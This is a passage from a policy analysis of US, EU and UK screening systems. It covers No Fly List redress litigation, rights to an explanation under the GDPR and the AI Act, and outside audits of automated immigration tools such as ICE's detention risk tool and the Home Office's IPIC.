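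The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List* (2016) sets out two requirements for listing a person. The record must identify the person well enough for an official to tell whether a traveller is the same person. The evidence must also amount to reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that, together with sensible inferences from them, reasonably support the conclusion that the person is or has been involved in terrorism. The executive branch chose this standard, and no statute requires it.

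Before putting someone on the No Fly List, the Screening Center must also find that he poses a particular kind of threat. According to *Long v. Bondi*, a federal appeals court ruling (Rushing, 2025), he must either threaten an act of terrorism against an aircraft, the United States itself or American facilities or interests abroad, or threaten a violent act of terrorism somewhere else and be capable of carrying it out. Nobody tells him he is on the list, so he finds out when he tries to fly.

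Officials have sometimes bypassed these criteria. After the attempted bombing of a flight on Christmas Day 2009, they added people to the No Fly List without any information that those people were personally involved in terrorism. Reviewing these additions took more than two years, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Reasonable suspicion is a low standard, which limits what even a perfect appeal could achieve. No court has put a number on it, but suppose it means a one-in-five chance that someone is a terrorist. If the government correctly lists 100 people who each just meet the standard, about 80 of them are innocent. None of the 80 could win by showing that officials had misapplied the standard, because officials applied it correctly. An innocent person has to dispel the suspicion, which is much harder than showing that he is probably innocent. Someone can remain on the watchlist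 even after a jury acquits him of terrorism.

The government has reason to accept a low standard, because it is trying to stop an attack before it happens and waiting for proof would often take too long. But a low standard makes it more important that innocent people can provide the fact that would clear them.

### The redress programme

When Secure Flight matches a traveller to the No Fly List and a TSA analyst can't rule him out, he can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). He may claim that the government has confused him with somebody else or that it was wrong to list him.

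When a traveller is mistaken for someone on the watchlist, the programme gives him a number to enter in future bookings, which helps Secure Flight tell the two apart. Most of the programme's useful work seems to be on these cases. Majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, who investigated the watchlist in 2023, learned that the programme receives 16,000 to 18,000 requests a year, 98% of them from people who aren't on the watchlist.

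The remaining people have a much harder task, and what they can do depends on who they are.

| What a challenge needs | Americans on the No Fly List before 2015 | Americans on the No Fly List since 2015 | Other people on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Refusal at the airport, never confirmed | A letter confirming the listing | No confirmation |
| Grounds | None | An unclassified summary, if officials think one is safe | Usually none |
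| Chance to answer | A complaint form | A written reply to the summary | A complaint form |
| Decision-maker | Terrorist Screening Center | Head of TSA, after a recommendation from the Screening Center | Terrorist Screening Center |

"Americans" here means citizens and lawful permanent residents. They made up fewer than 7,000 of the roughly 1.8 million watchlist records in November 2022. The government's best procedure for challenging a listing is therefore unavailable to nearly everyone on the wider watchlist, including a foreign student or businessman who can't board a plane to the United States.

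Regulations provide for a "timely" reply, but in practice they have done little to ensure one. Officials stopped Saad bin Khalid, an American citizen, from boarding a flight from Pakistan in 2019. He received the government's reasons in January 2022 and its final answer that June.

### What the courts changed

Before 2015, a traveller who sought redress through DHS TRIP received a final letter in which officials refused to confirm or deny anything and wrote that they had made any corrections they thought necessary. The traveller could not tell from the letter whether the request had succeeded.

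Police arrested Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian student, when she tried to fly to a conference in Hawaii. In January 2014, a California judge found in *Ibrahim v. DHS* that she was on the No Fly List because an FBI agent had misread a form. The government conceded that she was no threat. The agent could probably have corrected the mistake in minutes if anyone had asked him to check the form, but Ibrahim had to take the government to trial to find out about it.

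Five months later, the ruling in *Latif v. Holder* changed the procedure. The plaintiffs, 13 US citizens whom airlines had refused to carry, argued that DHS TRIP gave them no real way to object. One had lost his veteran's disability benefits because he couldn't travel. An Oregon judge called the process "wholly ineffective" and ordered the government to give the plaintiffs notice and reasons. She suggested that it could write unclassified summaries of the evidence or show the classified evidence to lawyers with security clearance. The government adopted the summaries, which is why the second and third columns of the table differ.

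In a later ruling in the same litigation, *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, limited how much more travellers could demand. It held that the revised procedure satisfied due process and that reasonable suspicion was a high enough standard.

The plaintiffs in *Elhady v. Kable* were 23 US citizens who could fly but suspected that they were on the watchlist. They described repeated searches, long delays and, in some cases, arrest at the border. A Virginia judge ruled in 2019 that the redress process was inadequate for them. The Fourth Circuit reversed the ruling in 2021, reasoning that the government hadn't stopped any of them from flying or entering the country, so the harm did "not rise to the level of constitutional concern".

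That ruling left a large gap, because a man whom officers question for three hours on every trip may give up flying even though no one has forbidden it. A Maryland judge had accepted this argument in 2020, but her court has to follow the Fourth Circuit. The appeals court reasonably worried that judges can't hold a hearing about every search and delay, since almost every air traveller puts up with them. But its test depends on the kind of restriction rather than on how much harm the restriction does.

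*Kovac v. Wray* tested whether the government had the power to keep a watchlist at all. Five citizens argued that Congress had never clearly authorised one and that DHS TRIP gave them no meaningful opportunity to correct mistakes (Fifth Circuit, 2024). In the trial court, Judge Starr (2023) acknowledged that the process left most passengers "in the dark", but ruled for the government because Congress had told TSA and the FBI to identify possible terrorists and choose a way of monitoring them. The appeals court upheld the watchlist on the same ground, according to The Washington Times (2024), and the plaintiffs asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case. The litigation settled the question of legal authority in that circuit but gave travellers no new information.

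The government could also avoid defending a listing in court by cancelling it, without ever explaining why it had listed the person. It took Adis Kovac off the No Fly List while his case was going on, and the court then dismissed his claim about the right to travel as moot, meaning that there was no longer a live dispute to decide.

*FBI v. Fikre* (2024) made it harder for the government to end a lawsuit by taking the plaintiff off the No Fly List. Yonas Fikre sued over his listing, and the government removed him and promised not to put him back on the basis of the information it then had. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this was not enough to make the case moot. The promise did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things again, and because the government had not disclosed what those things were, nobody could be sure he wouldn't do them. Justice Alito added in a separate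 opinion that the government would not necessarily have to disclose classified information to show that a case was moot.

Saadiq Long, an Air Force veteran, was among the first to benefit from *Fikre*. He learned in 2012 that he was on the No Fly List when he tried to visit his sick mother, and he sued in 2015. Officials removed him from the list while the case was pending and made almost the same promise they had given Fikre, so judges dismissed his challenge to the list. In August 2025, Judge Rushing held that *Fikre* required them to revive it. She also revived his challenge to the wider watchlist, because TSA had refused him two credentials he wanted for his work as a truck driver. People who have never been stopped from flying may therefore be able to sue by showing that the watchlist kept them from getting work. But ten years after Long sued, no court had decided whether he belonged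 on either list.

### A challenge under the present rules

*Khalid v. TSA*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in April 2026, shows most clearly how the revised procedure works.

Khalid had moved between the United States and Pakistan as a child. In 2012, when he was 16 or 17, FBI agents interviewed him about his activities and contacts in Pakistan going back to 2008, when he was 12 or 13. The unclassified summary he received ten years after that interview gave two reasons for his listing: his "association with a known terrorist organization" and doubts about how candid he had been with the agents. Judge Pillard (2026) quotes from the summary in *Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration*, but the quoted passages don't name the organisation, any contact or any false statement.

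Khalid replied through a lawyer that he had told the truth as well as he could remember and had no links to terrorists. It's hard to see what else he could have written, because a person can't prove that he has never associated with an organisation if he doesn't know which one the government means.

More detail about the government's concerns can help a traveller contest a listing. Pillard mentions an earlier traveller, Tarhuni, whom the government told that it was worried about the purpose of his trips to Libya in 2011 and 2012. That gave him something specific to answer. He sent a detailed account of what he had done there, and officials took him off the list, though the evidence against him may just have been weaker than the evidence against Khalid.

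Another weakness is that the Screening Center, which listed the traveller, also writes the recommendation to the head of TSA, who makes the final decision. In Khalid's case, the TSA chief's analysis "closely tracked" that recommendation. Pillard thought this was reasonable because the Screening Center has the expertise and the intelligence. It does, but the head of TSA therefore depends on the Center for nearly all the relevant information, and may have little basis for rejecting a recommendation despite having the power to do so.

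In this case, judges independent of both agencies read the secret evidence without Khalid or his lawyer. They asked whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate, not whether he was dangerous, and described this test as "highly deferential" on matters of national security. They concluded that the evidence was adequate and that the decision rested on permissible considerations, which rules out a listing based only on his being a young Muslim man of Pakistani descent. The finding has some value, because an innocent person would want somebody outside the agencies to look at the evidence. But people who can't see the evidence still can't tell whether it was strong or barely adequate.

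Applying the *Mathews* test, the court gave limited weight to Khalid's interest in flying because he could travel by other means. But Khalid was living in Pakistan, and a ship is a poor substitute for a flight across an ocean, even if the court's argument may work for a trip from Ohio to Chicago. Long, for instance, got back to Qatar in 2013 by taking a bus to Mexico and flying from there.

Khalid also had to bring his case in two courts. Federal law sends challenges to TSA's orders directly to an appeals court, which in such cases can't review the Screening Center's own decisions. He challenged his place on the wider watchlist in a trial court. The D.C. Circuit (2026) explains in a companion case that the trial judge decided she couldn't help him either, because taking him off the watchlist would automatically take him off the No Fly List, and only an appeals court may undo a TSA order.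 A person can therefore take each part of his complaint to a court without any court being able to decide all of it.

### What the Senate investigators found

The majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee concluded that people whom the government had misidentified or discriminated against had no meaningful way to resolve their problems. The staff counted at least 22 reasons why TSA or the border agency might search or question an American more closely. A traveller who cleared up one could still be searched or questioned for another on his next trip. Because officials explained neither reason, he might reasonably conclude that his complaint had failed.

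Many people are wrong about why officers stop them. TSA randomly selects most of the passengers it marks in advance for extra screening. Someone searched three times in a row may be sure that he is on a secret list when he has only been unlucky. The government could reassure him by telling him that he is not on one, but then its silence towards anyone else would suggest that they were.

According to figures the staff obtained, 710 citizens and permanent residents applied in fiscal years 2018 to 2022, of whom 99 came off the watchlist and five came off the No Fly List. The 710 can't include every American who complained, because the programme received more than 80,000 requests over the same period. If about 2% of those requests came from people on the watchlist, roughly 1,600 to 1,800 listed people applied, and the 710 are probably the Americans among them. In that case, about one in seven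 of those Americans came off the watchlist.

It's hard to say whether one in seven is a good rate, because that depends on how many of the others were listed correctly. If nearly all of them were, the programme works well, but if half were innocent, it fails most of the people it exists to help. Some removals may also reflect new information rather than an original mistake. The five removals from the No Fly List can't be expressed as a rate unless we know how many of the 710 were on it.

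The staff recommended that Congress require the department to work with the communities most affected to write a plan for "a real path" to redress. Many people had told the staff that the only effective way off the list was to sue. The experiences of Kovac, Fikre and Long fit that complaint, although the government might say it had received better information by the time it removed them.

### The case for secrecy

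The department's two main arguments to the investigators were that confirming who was on the watchlist could help terrorists evade security, and that disclosing its reasons could damage ongoing investigations.

The first argument is strong for people who are still allowed to fly. If ten plotters all asked whether they were on the watchlist, honest answers would show them which members the government had missed, and they could send one of those. Silence is harder to justify once an airline has turned a traveller away, because he already has good reason to suspect that he is listed. This is probably why the government could tolerate the *Latif* ruling, which required it to confirm little more than the traveller had already guessed.

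Disclosing reasons to anyone can expose a source. If officials describe a remark that a man made to two friends, he may work out which of them is an informant. Even a brief summary can be dangerous when few people knew the fact in it. But the risk depends on the particular evidence, so it doesn't show that officials must always withhold the name of an organisation.

When a person receives only a vague summary, a security-cleared lawyer could partly make up for the lack of full disclosure. Khalid guessed that the government had relied on statements by his estranged mother, whom he considered unreliable, but he couldn't check. The judges could see whether she was a source, but they knew little about the family. A lawyer with clearance could have heard Khalid's side, then read the file and, if his mother was a source, told the judges why they should doubt her.

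Britain uses special advocates for a similar purpose in some immigration and terrorism cases. These security-cleared lawyers see the secret evidence and argue on the person's behalf, but after seeing it they generally need permission to discuss the case with him. This protects the secret but weakens the defence. An advocate may read that the suspect met someone in Lahore on a certain date, for example, but be unable to ask him where he was. The arrangement therefore works best when the person has already guessed which facts matter.

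The government would have to give more lawyers security clearances and trust them not to reveal anything by accident. No Fly List cases are few enough to make this feasible, at least for Americans. It would be much less practical for thousands of people complaining about extra searches, but they are usually harmed less.

### Losing trusted-traveller status

A government can also punish people by taking away a privilege. Global Entry and TSA PreCheck give approved members quicker screening, and nobody is entitled to membership.

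Nicole Cleland, who observed immigration agents in Minnesota, lost both, according to her declaration in a federal lawsuit over the treatment of observers. She stated that in January 2026 an agent addressed her by name and told her he had facial recognition. Three days later, she learned that the government had revoked her membership.

If her account is correct, the software identified the right person, so a more accurate match would not have helped her. Her complaint would be about what officials did with the result. The timing makes retaliation plausible but doesn't prove it, because the border agency can revoke a membership for many other reasons. Somebody would have to see the agency's record of its decision to settle the matter.

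Due process may not help someone who loses an optional government benefit much, since courts are reluctant to protect a privilege that an agency can grant or refuse at its discretion. The First Amendment is more promising, because the government may not withdraw even an optional benefit to punish someone for protected speech, and several American appeals courts have held that people have a right to film the police in public. But the person has to show why officials acted, so even a good legal argument depends on learning the grounds for the decision.

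### What Europeans can find out

European courts have been more willing to demand an explanation, though the leading case is about a phone contract, not security screening. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract of about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, and it resisted, partly because it considered its method a trade secret.

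In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR entitles a person subject to an automated decision to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

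The judges connected this right with the right to challenge an automated decision. Yet they suggested that a company might satisfy it with a counterfactual explanation, which tells someone how far different data would have changed the result. Aisha's case shows that such an explanation can fail to reveal errors in the data. The GDPR reduces this problem by giving people a separate right to see the data held about them and have errors corrected. An applicant who uses both rights is in a much better position than one who learns only that a larger deposit would have helped.

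The ruling has less force in security cases, because governments can restrict these rights to protect national security, public security and criminal investigations. However, EU law doesn't let them withhold everything. In *ZZ* (2013), a case about a French and Algerian citizen whom Britain had refused to admit, the Court held that he must at least learn the essence of the grounds against him. In the passenger-records case of 2022, it accepted that officials need not disclose their screening criteria while dealing with a passenger, but held that the passenger must be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to sue. If she sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence. She must be able to examine them too, unless that would threaten the security of the state.

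On paper, this is better than what Americans get when they face extra searches under a secret rule. But passengers can use it only if they know that a screening match caused the trouble, and an officer at the airport may not tell them. Travellers refused an ETIAS authorisation will at least receive a decision, which they can appeal in the country that made it.

EU law allows a reply similar to the American letter when a person asks about police files. If the police lawfully refuse to show a person her data, the national privacy regulator can check the file for her, but it may tell her only that it has made the necessary checks. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that she can challenge that answer in court.

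### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to explanation to decisions in which an official takes part. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on results from most kinds of high-risk AI system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

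Article 86 would fill a gap because, unlike the GDPR, it doesn't require a decision to be "solely" automated. If an officer looked at a risk score and then refused an applicant, the applicant could still ask about the score. An explanation of the system's role might also show whether the officer did anything more than confirm the score.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles a person to an explanation of a decision but doesn't require anyone to reconsider it. A right to reconsideration would have to come from another law. EU or national law can make exceptions to the right to an explanation, and Article 86 doesn't apply where another EU law already provides the same right. The Act also doesn't cover systems used exclusively for national security. Article 86 will probably be of little use before December 2027 because the duties on high-risk systems don't start until then.

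The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act may also not cover the simplest kind of screening. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, which probably includes a basic name match against a watchlist. If so, a traveller stopped because he shares a wanted man's name could not ask for an explanation, even though a traveller flagged by an advanced risk model could.

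## Whether outsiders can audit the system

A system is auditable if someone outside the agency that runs it can find out how it decides and how often it errs. An explanation covers only one person's case. If a program wrongly flags thousands of people who have something in common, each of them could receive an honest explanation and still think the mistake was bad luck. Somebody has to look at many cases together to find the pattern.

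### Four things an auditor can examine

An agency can be open about one part of a system and secretive about the rest, so it matters which parts an auditor gets to see.

| What the auditor sees | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The rules or code | Which facts count, how much they count, and which results are possible | Whether the facts on file are true, or whether officials follow the result |
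| The input data | Wrong, missing or outdated records | What the software does with them |
| The log of individual decisions | What the software recommended, what the official did, and any reasons given | Whether either of them was right |
| The pattern of outcomes | Differences between groups, offices or periods | What caused the differences |

As with human reviewers, measuring the error rate requires a sample of cases with known answers. This is feasible for flagged people. If investigators re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen flags and find 150 mistakes, the error rate among all flags is probably between 13% and 17%.

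Missed threats are much harder to count. In the first airport example, the screen misses one real threat among nearly 999,000 cleared passengers. A random sample of 1,000 of them would have about a 0.1% chance of including that person. An auditor would do better to plant test cases, as airports do with fake weapons.

### Why software could be easier to inspect than an official

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that discrimination should be easier to prove when software is involved. An official accused of discriminating may lie about her reasons or not know them, since people often make up reasons afterwards without realising it.

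They concede that nobody can work out what a program will do just by reading its code. But an auditor can run it, change one fact about an applicant, and run it again. An auditor can't repeat a test this way on a border officer, who would remember the applicant from the first time.

They also distinguish the program that scores people from the program that builds it using past cases. People make most of the important choices when they set up the second program. They choose what it should predict, which facts it may use, and which past cases it learns from. Suppose a border agency wants to find smugglers and trains its software to predict arrests. If officers used to search one nationality more than others, they will have arrested more smugglers of that nationality, and the software will learn to flag people who share it. An auditor who knows that the software predicts arrests can see the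 problem immediately.

Kleinberg and his co-authors argue that software can be made easy to inspect, but only if the law requires agencies to keep every component, including the training data, and to let others examine and experiment with it. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. If an agency refuses access, outsiders know no more about its software than about an officer's private thoughts, and they can at least question the officer in court.

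### ICE's detention tool

When ICE arrests someone for deportation, it often has a choice between detaining the person and releasing them until an immigration judge decides the case. Since 2012 officers have had advice from software called the Risk Classification Assessment. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, describe how it originally worked:

1. An officer interviews the person and records any "special vulnerability", such as a serious illness or pregnancy.
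2. The software checks agency databases to see whether the law makes detention mandatory.
3. It rates the danger to the public as low, medium or high, mainly from the criminal record.
4. It rates the risk that the person will disappear in the same way, largely from answers to set interview questions.
5. It combines the ratings and recommends release, detention with the chance of bond, or detention without bond. It can also leave the choice to a supervisor.
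6. The officer agrees or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

People wrote the scoring rules, so an outsider with the documents could follow every step. The tool guided decisions about 350,000 to 450,000 people a year, and some scholars and advocates hoped it would reduce detention by limiting it to people who posed a risk.

Evans and Koulish found 19 versions of the rules. Supervisors had often overridden the software, and the agency responded by changing the scores for some offences and the thresholds for each level of risk. The software had once referred people rated medium on both risks to a supervisor for a decision, but it later recommended detaining them without bond. In February 2015 the agency replaced nearly all the flight-risk factors with the date the person had entered the country, which matched the Obama administration's policy of deporting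 recent arrivals.

These changes would have misled an auditor who had only the decision log. Supervisors overrode the software less often because the agency had changed it to fit what they were already doing, but the log would have made it look as if the software was getting better at judging risk.

According to the complaint in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a lawsuit over detention in New York, the agency also removed bond from the software's possible recommendations in 2015 and release in 2017. After that, the software could only recommend detention without bond or refer the case to a supervisor.

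Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the suddenness of the 2017 change to estimate its effect. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers could still release people against the software's recommendation, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. About half of the earlier releases had therefore depended on the software recommending release, so by the practical test, the software, or whoever edited it, had been deciding those cases.

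### How outsiders found the change

Koulish and a colleague began requesting records under the Freedom of Information Act in 2011. They received printouts of individual results, which didn't show how the software had produced them. In 2014 a larger group asked for the scoring rules. The Department of Homeland Security replied that it had no such records, which was hard to believe because it used the system nationwide.

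A law firm took the case for free. After appeals and a lawsuit, the parties signed a settlement in January 2017, the day before President Trump took office. The department eventually released the scoring values, training materials and summary results for 1.4 million assessments. The process took more than six years.

The rules contained a mistake that detainees could hardly have discovered. The software treated some people with charges related to domestic violence as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had excluded those charges. ICE then gave these people notices stating that no judge could review their detention. Immigration judges didn't see the software's results either, so even a detainee who insisted on a hearing couldn't have shown the judge the source of the error.

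The researchers also asked for the evidence behind the choice of risk factors and their weights, and received none. They could therefore determine how the software calculated risk, but not whether the people it rated as dangerous were more dangerous than anyone else.

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) found the problem by looking at outcomes. The NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al* recounts that the group also had to sue for the data. Hausman, then a doctoral student, compared decisions by ICE's New York office before and after early June 2017. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York set out his figures in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, an earlier name for the same case. In those figures, "low-risk" means that the tool itself rated the person low for both danger and flight.

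| New York decisions | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: released | 2,227 of 13,532 (16%) | 109 of 6,788 (under 2%) |
| Low-risk: released | 348 of 874 (40%) | 9 of 322 (3%) |
| Low-risk: offered bond | 61 of 874 (7%) | 3 of 322 (1%) |
| Low-risk: detained without bond | 465 of 874 (53%) | 310 of 322 (96%) |

ICE denied having a policy of refusing release. An official pointed out that about 85% of the office's arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with a criminal conviction or pending charges, and that more people were missing their hearings. This could explain some of the fall in releases across all cases, but it is a poor explanation for the fall among people the tool rated low risk, because that rating already took criminal records into account.

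The figures don't show that ICE should have released any particular person. José Velesaca, the named plaintiff, had two drunk-driving convictions, and an immigration judge refused him bond because of them. The figures also can't separate the effect of the software from that of instructions to staff. Releases fell more steeply in New York than in Hausman's later study, which fits the plaintiffs' claim that the New York office had also adopted its own policy.

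Detaining nearly everyone also deprives auditors of the evidence they need to check the tool, because nobody can observe whether a detained person would have come to their hearing. Even if none of the 12 low-risk people who got release or bond after June 2017 absconded, the sample is so small that the true rate of absconding could plausibly be as high as 22%. If none of the 409 from the earlier period had absconded, that upper limit would have been below 1%. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an estimate that software could allow New York to jail 42% fewer criminal defendants before trial with no increase in crime. Researchers could make that estimate only because judges had released many defendants and their later behaviour was recorded.

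### What the New York lawsuit achieved

In March 2020, a month after the plaintiffs sued, Judge Alvin Hellerstein granted an injunction requiring ICE to consider each person individually. His opinion cites earlier cases in which judges inferred a policy from numbers despite an agency's denials. In one, an agency had applied a schedule of fines in over 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in eight. Outcome data can therefore help to prove that an agency has a rule it denies having.

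Later that year the plaintiffs' lawyers went back to court. The ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* reports their claim that ICE had kept using the altered tool. ICE settled in 2022 but still disputed the allegations, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). The settlement required the agency to consider release in every covered case, write down its assessment, and send regular reports to the plaintiffs' lawyers, who in effect audited it for three years.

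Those reports showed that little had changed. Between January 2024 and February 2025, mostly under President Biden, the office released one person and offered bond to nobody, according to a motion described by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. A judge then ordered ICE to comply. *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, by the Bronx Defenders, one of the groups that brought the case, explains that ICE must agree a compliance plan and that each day of non-compliance adds a day to the monitoring. The lawyers could see the problem much sooner this time because they no longer had to sue for the data, but the data alone didn't get anyone released. They had to return to court to enforce the settlement, as they had with the injunction.

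### Britain's visa-streaming tool

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used software to sort visa applications into red, yellow and green. Officials made the final decisions, but red applications got more scrutiny. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court because it took nationality into account. Computer Weekly reported that the department admitted it had a list of riskier countries but would not name them.

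The charity argued that the tool discriminated by race. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* explains that the charity also argued the tool was irrational because it created a feedback loop. Applicants from "suspect" countries were more likely to be refused, and the refusals then justified keeping those countries on the list.

A loop like this can also mislead an auditor. Suppose a tool rates one country green and another red, although 10% of applicants from each don't qualify for a visa. Officials refuse only those 10% from the green country, but they look harder for faults in applications from the red country and refuse 20%. An auditor who compares the colours with the refusals will find that red applicants are twice as likely to be refused, and may conclude that the tool predicts risk well. To discover the error, she needs results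 that the colours couldn't influence, such as officials' decisions on a random sample of applications with the colours hidden.

On August 3, 2020, before any hearing, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool (UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020)). The department rejected the claim of racial discrimination, according to HuffPost UK. The charity got what it wanted, but no judge ruled on whether the tool was lawful, so the case set no precedent.

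After halting its visa algorithm, the Home Office would temporarily ignore nationality and sort applications by "person-centric attributes" such as previous travel, according to Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*. People whose passports let them travel without visas tend to have travelled more, so a rule that never mentions nationality could still sort people in much the same way as one that does. To find out whether it did, an auditor would have to look at the outcomes as well as the rule.

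### The tool that chooses which cases to work on

Another Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends which case an official should take up next and what action to consider. ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by Britain's Information Commissioner on a request for documents, includes the department's description of the tool. The department says IPIC follows rules that staff wrote and was not trained on data. It does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation, with no targets for either, and the department checks random samples every year.

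The campaign group Privacy International obtained user guides and other documents after a year of requests. According to its *Automating the hostile environment*, the tool draws on data about people's health, detention and, for those wearing electronic tags, their movements. Officials must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Officers using ICE's tool likewise had to give reasons only when they disagreed. Both designs make it easier to agree, and they leave auditors with a log that contains no reasons for agreeing.

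Privacy International and the Home Office disagree about what IPIC does. Privacy International reads the training materials as showing that the tool makes recommendations about bail conditions and deportations. The Home Office told the Commissioner that it doesn't recommend what conditions to impose. Both could be right if the software suggests that an official review someone's conditions without suggesting what they should be. The Commissioner read the unredacted documents and accepted the Home Office's account, but other outsiders can't check it because he also let the department keep the redactions.

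Even a tool that only sets the order of cases can strongly influence who faces enforcement. If the Home Office has time to act on 1,000 of 10,000 cases this year, those placed first are the most likely to be acted on. Each decision might be lawful on its own facts while the tool steers nearly all of them towards one group, and this would be visible only in the pattern of outcomes.

In August 2025 Privacy International asked the Commissioner to consider whether the department's use of IPIC is lawful. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that human review may be so weak that some decisions are in effect fully automated. The 2024 ruling had not settled whether using IPIC was lawful, since it concerned only whether the department had to publish the documents.

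### What governments have to publish

American agencies must publish an inventory of the AI they use and update it every year, under an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (M-25-21). They must also identify "high-impact" uses, in which the software's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. They are supposed to test these systems before using them, assess their impact and monitor them, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

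An inventory entry gives a system's name and purpose, but not its rules, data, log or error rate. Outsiders will probably use it mainly to work out what to ask for. In 2014 Homeland Security claimed to have no records on a system, and an agency would find it harder to make that claim about a system it has publicly listed.

The memorandum doesn't apply to AI that forms part of a national security system, which includes systems for intelligence work and many that handle classified information. This exclusion depends on the system rather than the agency, so it doesn't necessarily cover everything that ICE or TSA uses. But the budget office's guidance has also excluded software that only follows human-written rules from its definition of AI. Under that definition, ICE's detention tool might not have appeared in an inventory, even though it produced recommendations on hundreds of thousands of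 detentions a year.

Even when the public knows about a system, there may be no evidence that it works. Just Security's *DHS Must Evaluate and Overhaul its Flawed Automated Systems* criticises the Automated Targeting System, which the border agency uses to assess travellers. After two decades, DHS had published no empirical evaluation of the system's effectiveness, although GAO and the department's own inspector general had urged it to measure this.

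Internal watchdogs can examine secret rules that the public can't see, as Homeland Security's civil rights office did when it reviewed TSA's screening rules. In March 2025 the department moved to cut nearly all the staff of that office and of two ombudsman offices, one of which dealt with immigration detention. It argued that the offices were obstructing immigration enforcement. After advocacy groups sued, it said the offices would continue to perform their statutory duties, but an office can be required by law and still have too few staff to review screening rules.

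Britain has a more detailed form of disclosure. Central government departments are to publish records of their algorithmic tools in a public repository, according to *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. The standard allows exemptions, so a department may be able to omit the kind of detail that the Home Office withheld about IPIC.

The EU's AI Act creates a register of high-risk systems, but entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national supervisors can read. These entries leave out the description of the system's data and logic, which the public entry for a hiring tool would include. Police and border agencies also don't have to register a summary of their assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. Supervisors can demand documents directly,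 but a journalist or lawyer might never learn that a system exists. In practice the register will matter only once the Act's postponed duties on high-risk systems take effect.

### Secrecy and confidential audits

The main security argument for hiding a system's rules is that people could use the rules to evade the system. The Home Office told the Commissioner that anyone who knew how IPIC ranks cases could make sure their own case ranked low. The person who requested the documents replied that this would require knowing the weight of each factor and being able to change the factors.

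Each side is right about some of the information. If IPIC gave low priority to people without a valid passport, because they are hard to deport, someone who knew this could throw his passport away even if he didn't know how much weight each factor had. But people can't change their age or past convictions, and a list of the actions that IPIC can recommend wouldn't tell anyone how to avoid them.

Secrecy also protects less than it seems to. In *Carnival Booth* (2002), Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss pointed out that terrorists can test a secret passenger profile by taking harmless flights. The group sees which members are picked for extra searches and gives the bomb to one who never is. Publishing the profile would only spare them the test flights. Random searches work better against this tactic, because a member who wasn't searched on earlier flights may still be searched on the next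 one.

A government that has good reason to keep its rules secret can still let a trusted outsider see them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) already audits sensitive security programmes and removes the secret details before it publishes. Much of what it would need to publish about a screening system is fairly safe to release, such as how many people the system flags, what share of them turn out to be innocent, and whether that share differs between groups. The share of real threats that the system misses is more sensitive because a high figure could encourage an attack. The auditor might therefore report it only to a legislature's intelligence committee.

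The Information Commissioner's ruling on IPIC shows that an audit requires more than reading secret documents. He used his legal power to demand the withheld text, but he was deciding whether publication would help people evade immigration controls, so he had no reason to run the software on altered cases or count its mistakes. An auditor would need permission to do both, access to the input data and the decision log, and notice whenever the agency changed the rules. Without that notice, a May 2017 audit of ICE's tool would have been out of date within weeks.

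The public would still have to trust the auditor's findings, and an auditor that depends on the government for its budget or staff may become reluctant to report bad news. One partial remedy is to give the outcome data, with names removed, to people who have a reason to look for problems. Lawyers for detained people, not Congress or an internal watchdog, uncovered the fall in New York's release rate. The spreadsheet in which they found it contained nothing that would have helped anyone escape from custody.

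## Whether a wrong result can be undone

ICE had detained thousands of people in New York by the time lawyers uncovered the fall in the release rate there. If an audit finds errors, somebody still has to repair the damage.

Reversibility is the degree to which an agency or court can undo a wrong decision and its effects. Undoing one completely takes four steps:

1. correct the record that contains the mistake;
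2. correct the copies that other agencies hold, and any decisions they based on those copies;
3. give back what the person lost, such as a visa, a job or money;
4. compensate the person for whatever nobody can give back.

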